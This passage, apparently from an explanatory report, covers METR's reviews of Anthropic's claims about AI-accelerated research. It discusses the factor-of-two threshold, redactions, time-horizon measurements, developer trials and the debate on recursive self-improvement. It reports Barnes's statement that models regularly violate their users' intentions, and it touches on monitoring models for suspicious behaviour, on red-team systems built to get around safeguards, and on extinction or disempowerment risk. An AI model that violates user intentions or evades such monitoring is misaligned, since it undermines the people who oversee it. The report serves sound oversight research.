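METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It had its own test results, and Opus 4.6 had been in public use for months without any credible report of it automating an important field of research. This public record is reasonable evidence about a released model, but it would not help much in assessing a model that only Anthropic's staff could use. The review also did not cover Anthropic's more capable Claude Mythos Preview.

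METR recommended larger and more neutral surveys, with an answer option for chances below 1%. It also wanted Anthropic to track earlier signs of acceleration, such as changes in algorithmic efficiency and research spending.

### The August report and the factor of two

The next report, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), came out in August and covered models up to 15 July. Anthropic now rated the risk from automated R&D "low". It acknowledged that AI was making its research significantly faster. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), it also acknowledged that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code added to its main systems. But its public position was that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research.

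Anthropic thought it was below the threshold for two reasons. Its leading indicators suggested that the acceleration was "less than a factor of 2". Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the company was also fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused the speedup in 2025, although it believed its models had been a key factor in sustaining the faster trend since then.

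The private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just under a factor of two, and Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low. But *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company also wrote, in a sentence that did not appear in the public report, that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

METR read the private version of the report and other internal data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November. It agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed what it called Anthropic's "early warning threshold". From the private report's figures, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. It thought "roughly two" would have been more informative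 than "less than two".

METR is right about the wording, because although "less than two" is accurate for 1.97, nobody can measure the pace of AI progress precisely enough for a gap of 0.03 to matter. Still, most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by 15 July. The private report also allowed that a crossing could be plausible but less likely than not.

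The disagreement is partly about the purpose of an early warning. Anthropic treats the threshold as met when it *determines* that the conditions hold, so a 40% chance that they hold might not trigger anything. METR had raised a similar problem with the survey in May, because the most reassuring answer available was "less than 50%". If the purpose is to have safeguards ready in time, a substantial chance that the threshold has been crossed should be enough to start preparing them.

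Outsiders cannot settle the matter from the published evidence. METR's companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), put the company's recent progress at around twice its earlier pace, but METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who is responsible for carrying out the policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. Cotra, who had not seen the unredacted material, concluded from the published assessment that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

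### Anthropic's decision in November

Anthropic changed its position within days, in documents for its planned stock market listing. On 2 November, it warned in an amended prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In a second amendment on 10 November, it announced that it had met the threshold. It based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. The policy allows this because Anthropic only has to "observe or expect" a doubling.

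The day before, Anthropic had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. The two statements are compatible, since the earlier one was about a single model and the later one was about where the company's research is heading. Anthropic did not name the future models it had in mind, or say how much acceleration it expected from them and when, so nobody outside the company can check the decision.

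Several of Anthropic's own plans apply once the threshold is met. It intends to keep central logs of all critical AI development and have AI search them for security threats and for suspicious behaviour by employees or models. It also plans ambitious security projects, which it had launched by April, and thorough tests of its models' goals and behaviour. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company had already completed one planned safeguard in October, a system for finding ways around its other safeguards. It had aimed to make the system at least as good at this as the outsiders it pays to do the same work.

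Anthropic's recommendations for the industry go much further. It thinks a developer at this threshold should be able to make a strong argument that its models are safe from theft by well-resourced attackers, including top-tier states not bound by a credible safety regime. Even the developer's chief executive should not be able to misuse the models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic does not promise to meet this standard unilaterally.

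It is less clear whether the decision makes outside review mandatory. Anthropic must get a full external review when a heavily redacted risk report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the AI R&D threshold. If no current model crosses it, this requirement may not apply until the expected models arrive. In its filing, Anthropic said it was still evaluating the implications.

On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). A pause in general release does not by itself stop a company from training models or using them for its own research, and Barnes thinks the danger begins there. If Anthropic continues both, the gap between its internal models and those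 that outsiders can examine will grow, as she warned in 2025.

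## What measurements in 2025 and 2026 showed

In 2025 METR published two results that seemed to contradict each other. In a March paper, Barnes and her co-authors estimated that the best model had a time horizon of about an hour and found that this figure had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In July METR published a trial in which AI tools made experienced programmers slower.

### How METR measures a time horizon

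METR researcher David Rein explained the method in a 2026 interview alongside Barnes, which The Transcript Desk published as *The AI Progress Chart Everyone Is Misreading*. METR gives people and models the same tasks in nearly identical computer environments. The easiest tasks, such as spotting which file holds a login key, take a person a second or two. Computing basic statistics from a data file takes 5 to 15 minutes, and the hardest tasks take 10 to 15 hours. METR timed people on about two-thirds of the tasks and estimated the times for the rest.

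It then fits a curve to each model's results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, *h* is the model's time horizon, and *b* sets how sharply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the model has a one-half chance of success. If *b* were 1, a model with a one-hour horizon would succeed at a third of two-hour tasks and a fifth of four-hour tasks.

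The 50% figure can mislead. According to Barnes and Rein's interview, models either always succeed or always fail at almost all tasks, so a one-hour horizon means roughly that a model can reliably do half of the hour-long tasks.

The same proportional increase in time horizon is also harder to achieve at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were barely harder for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes, so getting from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than getting from 30 minutes to five hours. The figures apply mainly to software. In a January note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) warned that horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter.

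### Why AI tools slowed programmers down

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial, in which 16 developers did 246 tasks on mature software projects they had worked on for five years on average. Researchers randomly decided for each task whether the developers could use AI. When allowed, they mostly used a code editor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Barnes was again a co-author.

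They expected AI to cut their time by 24%. It increased it by 19%, yet afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%.

Both results can be right because METR measured different things. A time horizon measures what a model can finish alone when a computer checks the answer, whereas the trial compared experts working with and without a model. These experts already knew the code well, and their projects had standards that automatic tests don't cover.

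In *Research Update* (2025), METR had an agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 tasks from two of the trial's projects. The agent's code passed the original developers' tests 38% of the time, about what its one-hour horizon would suggest for tasks averaging 1.3 hours. METR then reviewed 15 attempts by hand and found none that a project could accept without changes. Even when the code worked, the agent had left out tests or documentation, or had written code that was too awkward to maintain.

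This explains only part of the slowdown. METR estimated that a person would need 42 minutes on average to fix the agent's work, which is less than 1.3 hours. But the reviewers who made that rough estimate could consult the finished human solution. Developers in the trial had no finished solution to consult, and they also had to write instructions, wait for the model and work out whether to trust the result.

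The trial is closer to what Barnes wants to know about AI R&D, because research speeds up only if the people doing it get more done. But its participants maintained old software with exacting standards, whereas much research code has to work only long enough to finish an experiment. The time-horizon results may be a better guide to that work. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) described the trial as a snapshot of early-2025 AI and the method as promising for early warning of automated AI R&D.

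### The trial that METR could not repeat

METR started a larger trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. In a February update, METR (2026) reported that AI now seemed to reduce task time by 18% for developers from the first trial and by 4% for new recruits. Both uncertainty ranges included no effect.

METR considered these numbers unreliable. Some developers refused to take part because they would have to do half their tasks without AI, and METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of participants admitted to holding back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand. The missing developers and tasks are probably the ones AI helps most, so METR thought its estimates were likely too low.

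The clearest sign of progress was therefore that developers no longer wanted to work without the tools. This is weak evidence that the tools made them faster, since the first group had also liked tools that slowed them down.

### What Barnes said in 2026

In May 2026 Barnes published a short statement, which *The situation we are in* (Haggstrom, 2026) reprinted in full. She wrote that people outside the field sometimes assume experts have AI under control, but that as an expert she wanted to be clear that "we are *not* on top of it". She thought developers were probably on track to build systems that could cause human extinction or permanently disempower humanity, quite possibly within a few years.

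She complained partly about basic competence. She said that models regularly violate their users' intentions, companies train on material they meant to avoid, and security probably isn't good enough to stop adversaries from stealing dangerous models. She added that METR and similar groups were struggling to build benchmarks fast enough or even to read all the safety claims developers make.

Barnes concluded that any "reasonable" civilisation would go much more slowly. She gave no new estimate of the risk, and the case for delay is the one she had made in 2025, that getting the benefits a little sooner is worth little compared with the danger. Her remarks about METR's workload are stronger evidence because she was describing her own organisation, whose developer trial had just broken down.

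In the interview with Rein, Barnes was more cautious about timing. When the host, Tim Scarfe, asked how AI could come to improve itself autonomously, she put the chance of this happening in 2026 at a "low single-digit percentage", which she considered very unlikely but not unlikely enough to rule out. In the scenario she described, time horizons would grow faster on tasks with a clear score, and developers would then find ways to get the same ability out of models on messier tasks. Large numbers of agents would share a store of knowledge and make the gains in training and efficiency that she had described in 2025.

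Scarfe objected that intelligence is the ability to acquire new abilities, and that a language model is more like a library. Barnes accepted that models generalise worse than people and need more examples to learn from. She thought the models' speed, low cost and knowledge could partly make up for this. For example, a model that designs code badly can rewrite it from scratch each time.

She also questioned whether research "taste" is a separate barrier. She thought much of it was the ability to predict which experiments will work, which a model that has read the literature might learn from a modest amount of training data. She called large gains from such training somewhat unlikely but plausible. Good results on long tasks are already some evidence of judgment, because an agent has to choose its approach and divide its time before it gets any final score. This evidence is limited because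 METR's tasks still come with a goal that somebody else has chosen.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

By autumn METR was studying the question more directly, at Anthropic itself. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the project at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let METR use its models for free, mostly for data analysis.

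The assessment, published on 5 November, relies heavily on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. METR compared how fast the score was rising before and after October 2025:

acceleration factor = recent points per year / earlier points per year

In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) comments on METR's graph and gives the recent trend as 29 points a year. If that is 1.9 times the earlier trend, the earlier trend was about 15 points a year.

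| Estimate by METR | Acceleration factor |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models on the index | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range under other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| Overall judgment for well-specified tasks | About 2, with 1.3 or 3 also plausible |

METR offered two possible explanations for the drop to 1.4. One is that Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was and mean that 1.9 overstates the change. The other is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. The published figures don't show which is right.

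What looks like a faster trend could also be a single jump. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone looking only at public models could see steady progress apart from one leap, when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models. METR's data on unreleased models make that view hard to defend. But dprkay found that a jump followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep also fits well. Even on this more sceptical reading, progress is clearly faster than before.

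METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. If progress is now 1.9 times as fast as before, AI would account for about 0.7 of the 0.9 increase, so AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. If the true factor is 1.4, AI alone would have made it about 1.3 times as fast. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. Other causes probably mattered more in late 2025.

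The 80% is the hardest figure to check because Anthropic redacted the reasons for it. METR disclosed that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain how to combine it. METR also did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models. Readers have to trust METR's judgment, though it does not seem to have been hoping to confirm this result. Mowshowitz notes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration.

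Estimates of how much more individual researchers get done vary widely. Anthropic reported that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. METR's Thomas Kwa used that figure in July to calculate that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output, assuming the new code was as good and as concise as the old (Kwa 2026). Some of his METR colleagues disagreed. Cotra's own rough estimate is a tenfold gain, and she cites informal reports from Anthropic staff of a 12-fold gain. She did not base her estimate on those reports, which may be unreliable, since the developers in METR's first trial could not tell whether AI had made them faster or slower.

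### The November update on time horizons

METR's time-horizon tests had meanwhile become too easy. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Cotra recalls that the leading model in January 2026, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours. Opus 4.6 soon reached about 12 hours, but the test had so few long tasks that the confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra had predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year.

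Kinniment and colleagues, including Barnes, published an update on 20 November, for which METR had added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage by MIT Technology Review, reports that progress was still exponential on tasks that a computer can check. It puts the doubling time before the update at four months, compared with the seven months METR had reported in March 2025.

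A rough calculation can start from Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February 2026. With a doubling time of four months, the time needed to reach a 40-hour task, a normal working week, would be:

doublings needed = log2(40 / 12) ≈ 1.74

time needed = 1.74 × 4 months ≈ 7 months

Counting from February gives September 2026. This calculation assumes a steady trend and is not a forecast or a measurement, and a model that reached the mark would still fail half the time. Opus 4.6 had already passed the mark if its true horizon was 66 hours, the top of its confidence interval, but if it was 5.3 hours, the bottom, models would not get there until early 2027.

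The lengths of the time horizons are less certain than their rate of growth. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for error in the human task times. Doubling times changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At four months per doubling, an error that large would shift the projected date by almost five months either way.

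The gap is larger when the tasks come from a company's own staff. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time horizons at 80% success on METR's scale with internal data from OpenAI and Google. His estimates for METR's scale were 33 times as long as OpenAI's horizons and 41 times as long as Google's. He derived the METR figures from another benchmark index, so the exact multiples are uncertain, but OpenAI also found that its models did worse on employees' real tasks than on METR's original tasks.

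Newsroom America reports that METR tested judgment separately by having models design new AI evaluations, which its researchers scored. The researchers found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Barnes has suggested that good performance on long tasks already shows research judgment. Designing evaluations is part of AI research, and the models' poor results there suggest that such judgment doesn't carry over well to choosing what to test.

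### Whether the speedup can feed itself

Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research organisation, thinks people conflate two conclusions from the Anthropic assessment: that AI will fully automate AI R&D sooner than expected, and that progress will then keep accelerating by itself. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) becomes much more confident in the first and moderately more confident in the second.

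He divides the loop into three steps and asks how much each has to offer, even with a fixed stock of chips:

- **Better models provide more research labour.** Davidson now thinks this step is much stronger than he did, because research labour seems to have grown very quickly for about two years' worth of normal progress in capabilities.
- **More labour increases total research effort.** This looks only slightly stronger. Anthropic sped up without faster growth in training compute, so chips are not an absolute limit, but they could still cap progress at several times today's pace.
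- **More effort produces better models.** This looks a bit stronger, since some of the recent progress seems to have come more easily than expected.

The loop accelerates only if each round of improvement leads to a larger one. In an invented example where each gain produces another 0.8 times as large, the gains shrink toward zero and add up to five times the first. If each gain is instead 1.2 times as large as the last, the gains keep growing until something else stops them. A doubling of Anthropic's speed is compatible with either case. Cotra shows that a simple extrapolation of compounding acceleration leads to superintelligence within a year, while Davidson thinks it "could still go either way".

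Eryk Salvaggio doubts that the measurements are much evidence about such a loop. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) argues that companies train models intensively on problems whose answers a computer can check, and that benchmarks then measure the same kind of problem, so higher scores needn't mean that models are gaining the other abilities they would need to improve themselves. Findings from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, give this some support. The three measures on which it found acceleration were concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check.

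Salvaggio also cites an experiment in which agents worked on questions from unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a leading AI conference. The researchers who wrote the papers graded the work. The agents could set up experiments, but they didn't make good use of feedback or start again when an approach had clearly failed. He fears that many copies of one model, left to themselves, would repeat the same ideas.

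He is wrong to suggest that Anthropic commissioned METR's report in the usual sense, since Anthropic didn't pay METR, but his main objection doesn't depend on that. The objection is strongest against a research loop that runs without people. If people still choose the questions and abandon the dead ends, agents can speed up research without being able to do either themselves, and METR may have observed this at Anthropic.

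The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor was not surprised that models fell short on METR's open-ended tasks. Newsroom America reports that he welcomed the more creative tests but said a fuller understanding would take much more work. Models are improving on at least one of the tasks, designing evaluations. METR rated the evaluations designed by newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on this kind of work to remain hard to establish because it can't be timed or scored automatically.
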